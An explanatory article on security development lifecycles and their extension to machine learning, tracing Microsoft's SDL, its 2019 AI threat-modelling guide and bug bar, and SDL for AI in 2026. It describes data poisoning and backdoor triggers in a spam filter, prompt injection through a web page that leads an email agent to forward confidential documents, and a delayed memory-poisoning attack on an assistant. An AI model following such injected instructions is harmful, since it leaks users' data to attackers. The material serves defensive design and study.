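# Security development lifecycles for machine learning: how AI security guidance reaches engineering tools

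## What a security development lifecycle is and what machine learning changes

A security development lifecycle (SDL) is the set of security tasks that a company builds into its software development, from the first design review to the response to vulnerabilities found after release. The best-known version is Microsoft's, which became compulsory inside the company in 2004. Since about 2019, companies and governments have written versions for machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training data as well as code. Much of this newer guidance is still text, which takes effect only when an engineer reads it and acts on it. So when a company tells customers that it follows an SDL, it may mean that its build system blocks releases that break the rules, or only that the rules are written down.

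### From Code Red to a company-wide process

In July 2001 a worm named Code Red spread through machines running Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server. Steve Lipner, then Microsoft's head of security response, learned of it from a 2 a.m. phone call, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*, which draws on an oral history Microsoft published. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) traces the worm to a one-line error in code that ran by default in IIS 4 and 5.

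Six months later Bill Gates sent all staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", and the company paused development to work on security. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all Microsoft engineers, write that it halted all new software development for two months. eWeek's timeline records a narrower pause, in which Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects in February 2002 for security training. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes these "security pushes" as a compressed version of work that belonged in every phase of development. Some of the products were nearly finished when the pushes began.

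The SDL spread that work out again. Late in 2002 Microsoft added a Final Security Review, which a team independent of the product group carries out before release. The whole process launched in July 2004, according to Lipner's account in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. It covered any software that handled sensitive information, ran inside organisations or connected to a network, which left out little beyond stand-alone products such as games for very young children.

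### The claimed reductions

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft introduced the SDL, vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista and, in Microsoft's SQL Server database, by 91% from the 2000 version to the 2005 version. They cite only a shortened web link for both figures.

The Vista number probably comes from first-year counts by Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft. Wilson, in *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, gives 36 fixed and 30 unfixed vulnerabilities for Vista against 68 and 54 for XP, a fall of 46%. Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1* has 65 fixed for XP instead of 68, which brings the fall to 45%. Computerworld reported an XP total of 129, which would make it 49%. The exact percentage matters less than the choice of baseline, though. XP came out in 2001, and critics told Jones that of course a newer system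 beat it. When he compared Vista with XP Service Pack 2 over the same year, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*, the gap in critical or important bugs fixed shrank to 28%. (Service Pack 2 had security improvements of its own, so 28% may understate the effect of everything Microsoft had done since 2002.)

There is less public evidence for SQL Server. A 2008 Microsoft blog post cites the database as proof that the SDL works outside Windows but gives no figures. In NCC Group's *Which database is more secure*, David Litchfield, an outside researcher known for breaking database security, called the SDL the most important reason for SQL Server's low count of flaws. He rejected the idea that nobody was looking for them, since he knew good researchers who were. His data include only flaws that someone had reported and the vendor had fixed. Microsoft's *More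 information about the SQL stored procedure vulnerability* (2008) shows that the later version was not free of flaws, since SQL Server 2005 had the same buffer flaw as SQL Server 2000.

None of these comparisons can isolate the SDL's effect, because there was no version of Vista built without it. Vista also added defences such as User Account Control, which limits what a program can do without an administrator's approval, and Wilson credits both these defences and the SDL. A Gartner analyst told Computerworld that companies were slow to move to Vista, and attackers and researchers have less reason to look for flaws in a system with fewer users. In 2005 Lipner and Howard themselves called firm claims about the SDL's effect "premature".

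Two other pieces of evidence seem better than the headline percentages. The first comes from the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who ran fuzz tests, which bombard a program with malformed input, on successive releases of Office. Lipner told Microsoft's developer magazine that the tests found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and only 7 potential ones in Office 2010. Because Kaminsky tested both versions, the drop can't be explained by people looking harder at one of them, but it could still reflect changes other than the SDL over those seven years. The second is a set of Microsoft slides from ACSAC, a computer security conference, that examine one by one 63 buffer-related flaws that affected older Windows versions but not Vista. Microsoft's engineers attributed 27 of the absences to annotations that give an analysis tool the size of each buffer, and 26 to the removal of banned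 functions. The slides offer a specific explanation of how the SDL prevented flaws, but they cover only successes and don't count the buffer flaws that got through. The SDL very likely reduced this type of bug, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### One flaw, followed through

A buffer overflow, the kind of flaw the Code Red worm exploited, happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Suppose a web server reserves 64 bytes for a visitor's name and copies in the name without checking its length. If 200 bytes arrive, the extra 136 overwrite neighbouring memory. That memory may include the address the program will jump to next, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the processor run their own code.

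The first chance to stop it comes at the design stage, when the team writes a threat model, which is a structured account of what someone could attack in the system, how, and what the team will do about it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* tells the team to draw the flow of data between components and mark each trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The visitor's name crosses a trust boundary when it passes from the public internet into the server, so the team should treat the name as hostile and record a task to test its length before copying it.

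A coding rule makes that task routine. Some C functions, such as strcpy, copy data without checking that the destination is large enough. *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010) tells development teams to list banned functions and replace them with safer ones in new code and, where appropriate, in old code.

Next, static analysis tools examine the program without running it. They typically convert source code into a tree, derive from it a graph of the paths that execution can take, and search the graph for patterns that break a rule. Here the pattern would be a path from network input to a copy with no length test on the way. Dynamic analysis tools run the program and observe its behavior. Fuzzing is one form of dynamic analysis, and a 200-byte name is the sort of input a fuzzer would try. Lipner and Howard found that fuzzing often caught errors that static tools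 had missed, but that neither caught everything, so in 2005 the SDL still required manual code review. In the simplified 2010 version, which Microsoft wrote for other companies, manual review was optional.

Microsoft uses "quality gate" to mean a standard that a team agrees on with its security adviser, such as dealing with every compiler warning before code enters the shared repository. Such a standard becomes a gate in the stricter sense when the build system automatically tests the code and rejects it if it fails.

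Say the overflow gets past all these checks and a tester finds it a month before release. Whether the fix can wait depends on the bug bar, a table that assigns a severity to each type of security flaw. An overflow that any stranger on the internet can trigger would have one of the highest severities. Microsoft's example bar allows no known "critical" or "important" vulnerabilities at release, and the company advised projects never to relax the bar once they had set it. A product can still pass the Final Security Review with exceptions, and if the adviser and the team cannot agree, executives decide.

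If the flaw ships anyway, engineers write a patch. For an overflow, this is often a few lines that add the missing length check. The engineers send the 200-byte name again to confirm that it no longer overflows, then distribute the update. Lipner and Howard also wanted a post-mortem after each reported vulnerability, so that the team could update its scanning tools to catch the same mistake.

### Four levels of guidance

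The advice about the visitor's name stays the same along this route, but it can have four levels of force, which differ in how much they leave to the individual developer.

| Level | Form it takes for the buffer overflow | How a hurried developer can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | A coding standard bans strcpy | Never read the standard |
| Check | A scanner reports every use of strcpy | Ignore the report |
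| Gate | The build fails while strcpy remains | Obtain an exception |
| Safe default | The compiler adds overflow protection unasked | Turn the protection off |

The /GS option in Microsoft's C++ compiler is an example of a safe default, since it is on unless a developer disables it. It adds code that places an unpredictable value in memory between a function's buffers and its return address, and checks that value just before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address has to overwrite the value first, so the check fails and the program stops. The bug remains and the server still crashes, but the attacker doesn't get to run any code. The option protects the stack (the memory for a function's local variables) but not the heap, where the SQL Server flaw of 2008 was.

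The table does not rank practices by usefulness. Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL, according to Lipner and Howard, and it is still mostly done by a group of people who spend two hours in a room trying to think like an attacker. A program can find every call to strcpy, but checking whether the team imagined the right attacker is much harder to automate. *Evolving Microsoft Security Development Lifecycle* (2024) acknowledges that some SDL controls "may never be fully automated", even though results from Microsoft's static analysis engine, CodeQL, now feed a compliance system that triggers action automatically.

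### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Now suppose that instead of the name field, we have a spam filter that a company trained on a million labelled emails, and that it lets through any message containing a certain odd phrase. An engineer could read all of the code and find nothing wrong. The flaw is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and no single weight is at fault, so static analysis has very little to search for. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that ready-made static analysis for attacks on models was little explored, whereas some libraries for dynamic testing already existed.

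The ordinary security development lifecycle still applies to the conventional parts of a machine-learning product, such as servers, parsers and login pages, any of which can have a buffer overflow. But machine learning adds training data and model weights to the things that need protection. Someone who can edit the training set can change what the model does without touching the code repository, and someone who can replace the weights can do so without waiting for the next training run. Both need the access controls, version history and review that companies already give source code. Microsoft began publishing AI-specific guidance in 2019, and its general threat-modelling procedure now also lists models and training data as assets, alongside credit card data. The US standards institute NIST has since extended its own secure development framework to AI models.

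Machine learning also changes testing. The 200-byte name overflows the unprotected buffer every time, so one test is enough to show the flaw. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Even a model without randomness, such as an image classifier that always gives the same picture the same label, can mislabel a picture that differs by a few pixels from one it labeled correctly. Testers therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that a scorer judges to have succeeded. Whoever builds a gate on that rate has to decide how high it can be, a decision the strcpy rule did not require.

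Repair is the hardest part of the lifecycle to carry over to machine learning. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it offline. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for models already installed on customers' devices. Filters around a model can block some attacks, but changing the model's behaviour may require retraining, which can also change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. The engineers saw no clear way to confirm that a "patched" model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the weakness, partly because attacks designed against one model often work on another.

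The attacks occur at different stages. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves; the spam filter's odd phrase could have got there this way. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a finished model gets it wrong. In model stealing, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy. Training-data recovery also uses a model's outputs, but to reconstruct records from the training set or to establish that a particular person's record was in it.

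Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's, such as a hidden line in a web page that an AI assistant has to summarise. As in a buffer overflow, what should have been plain data ends up controlling the program. A program can prevent a buffer overflow by checking that the data fits in the memory set aside for it. But a language model receives both the developer's instructions and the attacker's web page as text, and no known test of comparable simplicity reliably distinguishes them.

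## Microsoft's threat modelling guidance for AI, 2019 to 2026

In November 2019 four Microsoft employees tried to make checking for attacks like these a routine part of the company's design reviews. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gave reviewers questions to ask about a machine-learning product and eleven attacks to look for. The four wrote it for a working group of AETHER, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI, as a supplement to the SDL's existing threat modelling. They also wrote an AI bug bar to go with it. Both documents are written guidance and follow the taxonomy in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar (lead author of the 2020 interview study) and four others.

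### Questions first, then attacks

Security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills. Marshall and colleagues wanted the two groups to be able to discuss threats without learning each other's jobs, so the first half of the guide consists of questions for both.

"Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies" groups its questions under three headings. Under training data, reviewers should assume that both the data and its supplier are already compromised. The paper calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect it and many teams trained on uncurated public datasets. The questions cover how a team would notice poisoned data, who can contribute to the training set, and whether the team could go back to an earlier model. The heading on harm to customers includes physical harm, such as a crash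 caused by a self-driving car that misses a stop sign. Under dependencies, the team lists its data suppliers, any ready-made models it uses, and outside companies that build products on its model. One of those companies might, for instance, use a face-recognition service to make deepfakes.

The second half describes the attacks, mainly for data scientists. Each entry has a description, mitigations, a comparable attack on ordinary software and usually a severity. Some mitigations are small and concrete, such as rounding the confidence scores that a model returns or setting a minimum time between queries. Others are summaries of academic papers. Marshall and colleagues introduce the mitigations as steps "in use today" at Microsoft, but for two of the attacks they recommend that the company invest in research, so at least those defences can't have been in use.

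The taxonomy is broader than the guide. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Adam Shostack, who writes and teaches about threat modelling, counts 11 attacks and 6 unintended failures in the taxonomy. An unintended failure needs no attacker. For example, a spam filter may get worse because spammers change their style. The AI bug bar by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covers only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. That limit is sensible for a security team, but it depends on the team being able to distinguish attacks from unintended failures. When Microsoft announced an earlier paper on securing AI, it warned that poisoning can go unnoticed while a model's performance gets worse for no obvious reason.

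### Each attack and its traditional parallel

The comparison with ordinary software gives a security engineer who has never trained a model some idea of how to respond. The parallel for targeted data poisoning is a trojaned host, a machine on which an attacker has hidden malicious software. In both cases, the attacker stays inside a system the company trusts, and the damage continues until someone finds and removes the source.

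| Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input that gets the answer the attacker wants | Remote elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have) | Critical |
| Altered input that causes random errors or lowers confidence | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Targeted data poisoning | Trojaned host | Critical |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Denial of service by a logged-in user | Important |
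| Model inversion (reconstructing private training data) | Covert information disclosure | Important; critical for sensitive or personal data |
| Membership inference (learning whether a record was in the training set) | Data privacy | None |
| Model stealing | Tampering or information disclosure | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
| Reprogramming a model for another task | None; treated as abuse of an account | Important to critical |
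| Altered object in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Malicious provider that recovers training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
| Tampering with a widely shared model | App store that unknowingly hosts malware | Critical |
| Backdoor from an outside company that trains the model | Compromised software update | Critical |
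| Flaw in the software underneath the model | Compromised open-source component | Up to critical |

Some of these pairings are strained. Marshall and colleagues compare a targeted altered input to elevation of privilege because the attacker is now in control of the model. But someone who gets one doctored email past a spam filter controls only one output, and how much privilege that gives them depends on what the output is used for, such as unlocking a door or sorting a newsletter. Model stealing fits worse. The guide's parallel, which ends in a question mark, begins with "read-only tampering". That is nearly a contradiction, because copying a model doesn't change it.

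Microsoft assigns no severity to membership inference. It classes the attack as a privacy issue because the attacker learns only that a record was in the training set and never sees the record itself. But if a hospital trained the model on cancer patients' records, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Without a severity, no rule in the bug bar can hold up a release, and any response depends on the privacy team. The AI bug bar nevertheless has a row for membership inference.

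Microsoft has since moved membership inference onto the security scale. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) lists it among the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security response centre would assess. In the version online in June 2026, its severity is moderate when the training data are confidential and low otherwise.

A bigger change is that severity now depends mostly on what the attacker gains. Under the 2023 classification, a manipulated answer that only the attacker sees is out of scope, and the severity rises if other people see the answer or if it affects decisions about them. By June 2026, a prompt injection was rated critical if it let an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user clicking on anything, and important if the user had to click. The same two levels apply to altered inputs. Doctoring a photo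 to fool an app that shows the result to nobody else would therefore have been a critical finding in 2019 but out of scope in 2023. This seems a fairer way to rate flaws, but the triage team now has to know what the product does with the answer and can no longer just look up the name of the attack.

In 2023 Microsoft counted poisoning as a vulnerability if the finder could show an effect that survived into the finished model, such as a backdoor that a particular input triggers. The June 2026 version of the severity table appears to have no category for poisoning. Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted flaws at its own discretion, so a report of poisoning might still get a severity. But an outside researcher can't tell from the table what severity to expect for the threat that Marshall and colleagues considered the greatest.

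### A design review for a spam filter

A hypothetical mail company retrains its spam filter every night on the messages that users marked "spam" or "not spam". The reviewers start with the guide's questions on training data. Does the team train on input from users? Yes, it trains on nothing else. Who can contribute? Anyone with an account can, and accounts are free. How would the team know if the data were poisoned? At the moment, it would rely on customer complaints.

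The guide's next question, one of its better ones, is how the reviewers themselves would attack the data to harm a competitor. They could open 500 accounts, subscribe to a rival's newsletter and report every issue as spam. In the reverse attack, a spammer could send junk containing an odd phrase to accounts he controls and mark it all "not spam" until the filter learns that the phrase is harmless. Neither attack involves breaking into anything. When Microsoft announced the earlier paper, it said that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset they are free to contribute to.

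Both are targeted poisoning, which Marshall and colleagues rate critical. Their mitigations include daily alerts on unusual shifts in the data and bagging, in which several models train on different random samples and vote, so that a few bad examples sway only some of the votes. They also name "reject on negative impact", a defence that tests whether new data make the model worse. For the spam filter it could work like this:

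1. Staff label 10,000 emails by hand and keep them out of the training data for good.
2. Each night the build pipeline trains one model on the existing million emails, and another on those plus the day's 20,000 user reports.
3. It tests both models on the 10,000 emails.
4. If the new reports lower accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points, or 30 emails, the pipeline throws the batch away and keeps the old model.

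| Night | Unusual reports in the batch | Accuracy without batch | Accuracy with batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | 98.0% | 98.1% | Accept |
| Tuesday | 4,000 that call legitimate mail spam | 98.1% | 97.2% | Reject |
| Wednesday | 300 that call spam with the odd phrase legitimate | 98.1% | 98.0% | Accept |

The gate stops Tuesday's attacker, who is trying to ruin the filter in general, but Wednesday's spammer succeeds completely. Only 10 of the 10,000 test emails contain his phrase, so accuracy falls by just 0.1 percentage points even though the new model gets all 10 wrong. The guide gives the same mitigations for indiscriminate poisoning, which it rates important, and targeted poisoning, which it rates critical. In this simple form, reject on negative impact is much better at catching indiscriminate poisoning, the less serious of the two.

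The team could improve the gate by training a third model without the reports from new accounts and listing the emails whose labels change. Three hundred messages with the same odd phrase would stand out to anyone who read the list, though this requires another training run every night. An attacker could also work slowly. A batch that lowers accuracy by 0.2 points passes every time, and ten of them lower it by 2 points, because each night's comparison starts from a model that the attacker has already damaged. Comparing with a model from last month as well would catch this.

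The gate will also reject some good data. If a new kind of spam looks nothing like the test emails, honest reports about it may lower the score, and the pipeline will reject the data needed to catch it. So staff have to keep renewing the test set, but not from user reports, because the attacker could then poison the test set as well.

The other review questions vary a lot in how far a pipeline could take them over.

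| Question in the guide, paraphrased | What the pipeline could enforce | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| How would you know if the data were poisoned? | Block a model whose accuracy falls too far | Choose the threshold and the test emails |
| Have you defined a well-formed input? | Discard reports in the wrong format | Define the format once |
| Can you go back to an earlier model? | Block release unless last week's model and data restore correctly | Decide how long to keep copies |
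| Does the model return raw confidence scores? | Fail the build if a score has more than two decimals | Decide whether callers need scores at all |
| What does trolling look like for this product? | Nothing until someone describes it | Decide what counts as abuse |
| How would you attack your data to harm a competitor? | Nothing | Think of the attack |

In this example, the person's work in the last row came first. Without the idea of the odd phrase, nobody would have known that the accuracy gate was too coarse.

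### Differential privacy as an invisible default

The mail company has to build every gate in that table itself. For membership inference, Marshall and colleagues wanted protection that developers would not have to think about. They hoped Microsoft's online platforms would apply defences such as differential privacy, so that the protection would be "inherited transparently" by services. They wanted this to work like Visual Studio, whose compiler adds protections such as /GS automatically.

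Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including a given record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who studies the finished model learns very little about whether the record was in the training data. With ε = 5, the outcome can be up to 148 times more likely, which is a much weaker guarantee. Training procedures usually achieve this property by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise.

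Differential privacy requires much more of the people who use it than the compiler option /GS, which slows programs slightly and works the same way in nearly all of them. With differential privacy, someone has to choose ε, and a smaller ε generally means more noise and a less accurate model. Someone also has to decide what counts as a "record". If one person filed a thousand spam reports, protecting each report separately may do little for that person. A platform could set defaults for these choices, but a medical model and a spam filter would probably need different ones.

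Microsoft's earlier guidance called differential privacy "a nascent field at Microsoft" and recommended research on how well it worked before anyone designed a way for platforms to pass it on. Microsoft's 2026 announcement of SDL for AI and the guides that followed do not mention it, so it is unclear whether any of the company's platforms now applies it by default.

### Shostack's objections

Shostack was glad to see the 2019 documents, since static analysis and fuzzing alone cannot secure AI systems, but he had several complaints.

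Shostack worried most about timing. Many of the questions assume the system already exists, so a reader might conclude that a security adviser leads threat modelling just before launch. He suggested putting them in the future tense, as in "how will you know?", which would take almost no effort. He seems right that the wording matters, even though the guide was meant for design reviews, which ought to happen early. If nobody asks the mail company about going back to an earlier model until a week before launch, and it has kept no copies of its training data, it has to delay or ship without them. Had someone asked at the start, keeping copies would have been a small addition to the plan.

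Shostack also wanted diagrams. In one of the taxonomy's scenarios, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan looks abnormal, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and pointed out that the attacker would need special privileges to put the altered image back into the clinical store. The taxonomy's description would be correct for the spam filter, because anyone can send an email. Whether an attack needs privileges depends on the system around the model, which a diagram can show but a general table can't. Microsoft later took a similar approach, rating flaws by their effect on a specific product.

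The guide's heading about changing "the way you view trust boundaries" puzzled him, because he saw no new kind of boundary there, only a reminder to include the ones around training data. That is true for the spam filter, since user reports cross from outside to inside just as a name typed into a web form does. But a team can check less about the reports. A program can measure the length of a name, whereas each of Wednesday's 300 reports was well formed and looked honest on its own. Perhaps the heading refers to this difference, though the guide doesn't say so.

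Shostack's last complaint was that the eight questions on customer harm include almost nothing on bias. He correctly counted three that concern trolling or bad publicity, which he attributed to Tay. The only mention of bias in the questions is of "overtly biased data, such as from trolls". This omits the harder case he raised, where training data represent the world accurately and carry its biases into the model. He allowed that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere in its release process. Microsoft now lists unfair treatment of demographic groups among the problems people can report, although it gives such reports no severity.

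### SDL for AI

In a February 2026 post, Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer, announced SDL for AI, an extension of the company's security lifecycle. The products had changed a good deal since 2019, when Marshall and colleagues mostly had classifiers in mind, models that take an input and return a label. Zunger was writing about assistants and agents, in which a language model reads documents, remembers earlier conversations and calls other programs.

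He gives several reasons why the older SDL is not enough. Unsafe input can now arrive through prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, stored memories and outside services, and it all ends up in the same place, which removes the separation between trust zones that the SDL assumed. The same input can produce different outputs. Some risks begin in the business process or the user interface, which the SDL did not traditionally cover. Models and tools also change too fast for reviews to keep up. The list of threats still includes poisoning, with a new example in which an attacker trains a login system to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as a skeleton key.

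The announcement names six focus areas and promises practical guidance on each "in the coming months". By October 2026 the results were uneven.

| Focus area | Closest public guidance since February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling for AI | Two guides, neither of which mentions SDL for AI |
| Observability (recording what a system did and why) | One guide, written as a follow-up to the announcement |
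| Protection of AI memory | A post on principles and product controls, and a longer practical guide |
| Agent identity and access control | A "least privilege for AI agents" pattern in a separate programme |
| Model publishing | None apparent |
| Shutdown mechanisms | A recommendation within broader advice on containing agents |

The threat-modelling advice has changed most since 2019. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to start by identifying what they want to protect, including users' trust, and to decide early what the system must never do. The mail company, for example, might decide that its filter must never permanently delete a message.

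In the post, Microsoft also advises against ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. It says impact should set the priority and likelihood should only shape the response. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't really count against multiplication, as long as impact is multiplied by the total number of failures rather than the chance per message. If an assistant handles 3 billion messages a day (again an invented figure), the failure happens 3,000 times a day, and multiplying its harm by 3,000 puts it near the top of the list. A better argument for Microsoft's rule may be that nobody can estimate likelihood well when an attacker is choosing the inputs.

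Microsoft's shorter guide, *Complete AI threat modeling*, recommends keeping outside input separate from the system's instructions in generative AI applications that handle sensitive data, and lists the 2019 guide as further reading. But the 2019 guide never mentions prompt injection. Its nearest entry is reprogramming, where a crafted query makes a model do a different task, and the remedies it gives are access control and closing the offender's account. Neither helps when the hostile text comes from a web page that a legitimate user asked the assistant to read.

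### "Not a checklist"

Zunger describes SDL for AI as a way of working and "not a checklist". He thinks teams that treat policy as a checklist miss real threats, and that AI products differ too much for one set of rules. He wants engineers to get examples, reusable patterns and automation, and to help write the requirements. Most of this is reasonable. The spam filter's accuracy gate would have satisfied any checklist that asked whether the company tests its data for poisoning, but it would still have let the spammer in.

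Microsoft announced SDL for AI as a way of working, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. The announcement rests on six "pillars" (research, policy, standards, enablement, cross-functional collaboration and continuous improvement) and names no specific tool, threshold or condition for release. A ban on strcpy is easier to check, because a team's code either contains the function or doesn't.

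The follow-up on observability partly supplies one. Microsoft describes an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them on, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to strangers. Conventional monitoring shows no errors, because every component ran normally. To reconstruct what happened, a team needs a record of which text went into each step, where it came from, which tools the agents called and with what permissions. In a long conversation, the records also need a shared identifier, since an attack can build up over many turns that each look harmless.

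Here Microsoft wants written requirements that teams can't treat as optional, and it says observability "should be a release requirement". This doesn't have to conflict with Zunger's flexibility, because a requirement can specify the result and leave the method to the team. Observability can also be tested. Before each release, a tester could plant a hidden instruction on a web page, let the agent read it, and ask a colleague who doesn't know the details to find the source from the logs alone. If the colleague failed, the release would wait. Microsoft's wording is softer, saying that a system that fails such a test "may not be ready for production".

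The guidance on memory comes closest to the inherited protection that Marshall and colleagues hoped for. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a shared document with hidden instructions that do nothing when the assistant first reads them. Days later an unrelated message triggers them, the assistant writes the attacker's text into its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every change to the user's schedule. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, classifiers look for prompt injection and remove it before anything goes into memory. Microsoft says it designed a further check to run on every explicit memory write and test whether the write matches what the user wanted. Customers don't have to build either of these. But a classifier can miss an attack in a way that the /GS check on an overwritten value does not, and Microsoft gives no figure for how often its classifiers do. Microsoft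 also says the features depend on configuration, licensing and availability.

Companies that build their own agents have to do more themselves. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* tells them to keep passwords, payment details and government ID numbers out of memory, to label each entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version, and to separate users' memories with access controls instead of instructions to the model. Automated gates could enforce much of this. A program can refuse an entry that has no source label, and a scanner can recognise most passwords and card numbers. It is harder to confirm that the user wanted the assistant to remember something, so a team has to rely on a classifier or ask the user.

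There is less guidance on the other focus areas. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* lists the pattern on least privilege for agents, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. It is part of the company's Zero Trust programme, in which systems verify every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption* reports that Microsoft recommends rapid shutdown mechanisms and limits on which tools an agent can use. Microsoft does not appear to have published a guide to releasing models under SDL for AI, even though the original SDL had a Final Security Review at the release stage.

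## The 2020 interviews with 28 organisations and what has filled the gaps since

A design review like the mail company's needs somebody who knows how people attack models. When Siva Kumar and other Microsoft engineers interviewed 28 organisations for their 2020 paper, only 5 said they had working knowledge of such attacks. The engineers then went through the security development lifecycle and listed twelve places where ordinary software had an established practice and machine learning did not. By 2026, nearly all twelve gaps have been at least partly filled, usually with a document rather than a tool.

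### Who the organisations were and what they said

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and the other ten were small or medium-sized. The largest groups were cybersecurity firms (ten), healthcare organisations (five) and government bodies (four). At each one, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Sometimes one person had both jobs.

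Sixteen organisations built their models with frameworks such as TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, which supply ready-made code for training. Ten used online machine learning services from companies like Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and only two built everything themselves.

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, and all knew the SDL for ordinary software. But only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

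The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion, four a backdoored model, three membership inference and two adversarial examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered the chatbot Tay, and one financial technology company mentioned it by name. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or on the software the model depends on, although scanning downloaded model files is now one of the better-developed kinds of check.

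Those votes add up to 29, although 28 organisations had one choice each. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, and it lists 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields, while the text gives 22. The most important discrepancy is in the paper's best-known number, the count of organisations that lack the right tools to secure their models. The introduction gives the number as 25 of 28, but the findings give it as 22 of 25, because three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. Perhaps someone added those three to the 22. The share is almost the same either way (89% or 88%), and it would still be 79% if all three government organisations had the right tools. Microsoft repeated the "25 of 28" figure when it announced a catalogue of attacks later that year.

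The sample is a bigger limitation, as Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. It has no startups, most of the organisations are in the United States or Europe, and security-sensitive fields dominate. The interviewers also picked organisations with fairly mature machine-learning work. These organisations should know more than average about attacks on models, so the typical company in 2020 was probably less prepared than the results suggest.

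### The belief that the libraries were already safe

Many of the analysts believed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch were secure against manipulation and had already withstood testing against it. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't say how many. They think analysts carried this expectation over from ordinary software, where people assume that a library from Google or Facebook has been through heavy security testing. Organisations that used machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle security.

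This assumption is sensible for ordinary flaws. Google can fix a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, and everyone who updates gets the fix. But the mail company's spam filter lets the odd phrase through because of 300 dishonest reports that Google never saw. The same copy of TensorFlow would have produced a sound filter from honest reports, so testing the library would not reveal the problem. The assumption is more reasonable for a customer who rents a finished model, since the provider trained it, but the customer still decides what to do with the model's answers.

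An analyst who thinks the supplier has dealt with attacks has no reason to ask for a testing budget, so anyone thinking of building a testing tool sees few buyers. In this sample, 26 of the 28 organisations relied on a framework or a service, so nearly all could assume a supplier had dealt with attacks. Experience may not correct this belief, because a poisoned filter sets off no alarm and the lack of alarms looks like proof that the library is safe.

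The paper has some evidence against the belief. TensorFlow was the only framework with consolidated security guidance, which dealt with traditional attacks and linked to separate tools for testing models against adversarial attacks. Users would have little need for those tools if the library already protected models from adversarial attacks.

### The twelve gaps in 2026

Five of the gaps concern development, three concern preparation for deployment, and four concern the response to an attack. The levels below are the four from the buffer-overflow example. They refer to what is publicly available, and individual companies may have gone further in private.

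| Gap in 2020 | Counterpart in ordinary software | What exists in 2026 | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository of attacks | MITRE ATT&CK | MITRE ATLAS | Written guidance, also in a form programs can read |
| Secure coding practices | Coding rules for C, Java and Python | Design guidelines in research papers; Microsoft's guides | Written guidance |
| Static and dynamic analysis | Code scanners and fuzzers | Attack libraries; scanners for model files | Check |
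| Auditing and logging | System logs that feed a central monitoring tool | Microsoft's guide to observability | Written guidance |
| Detection and monitoring | Detection rules in a shared format (Sigma) | Prompt-injection classifiers in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Safe default in some products; no shared rules apparent |
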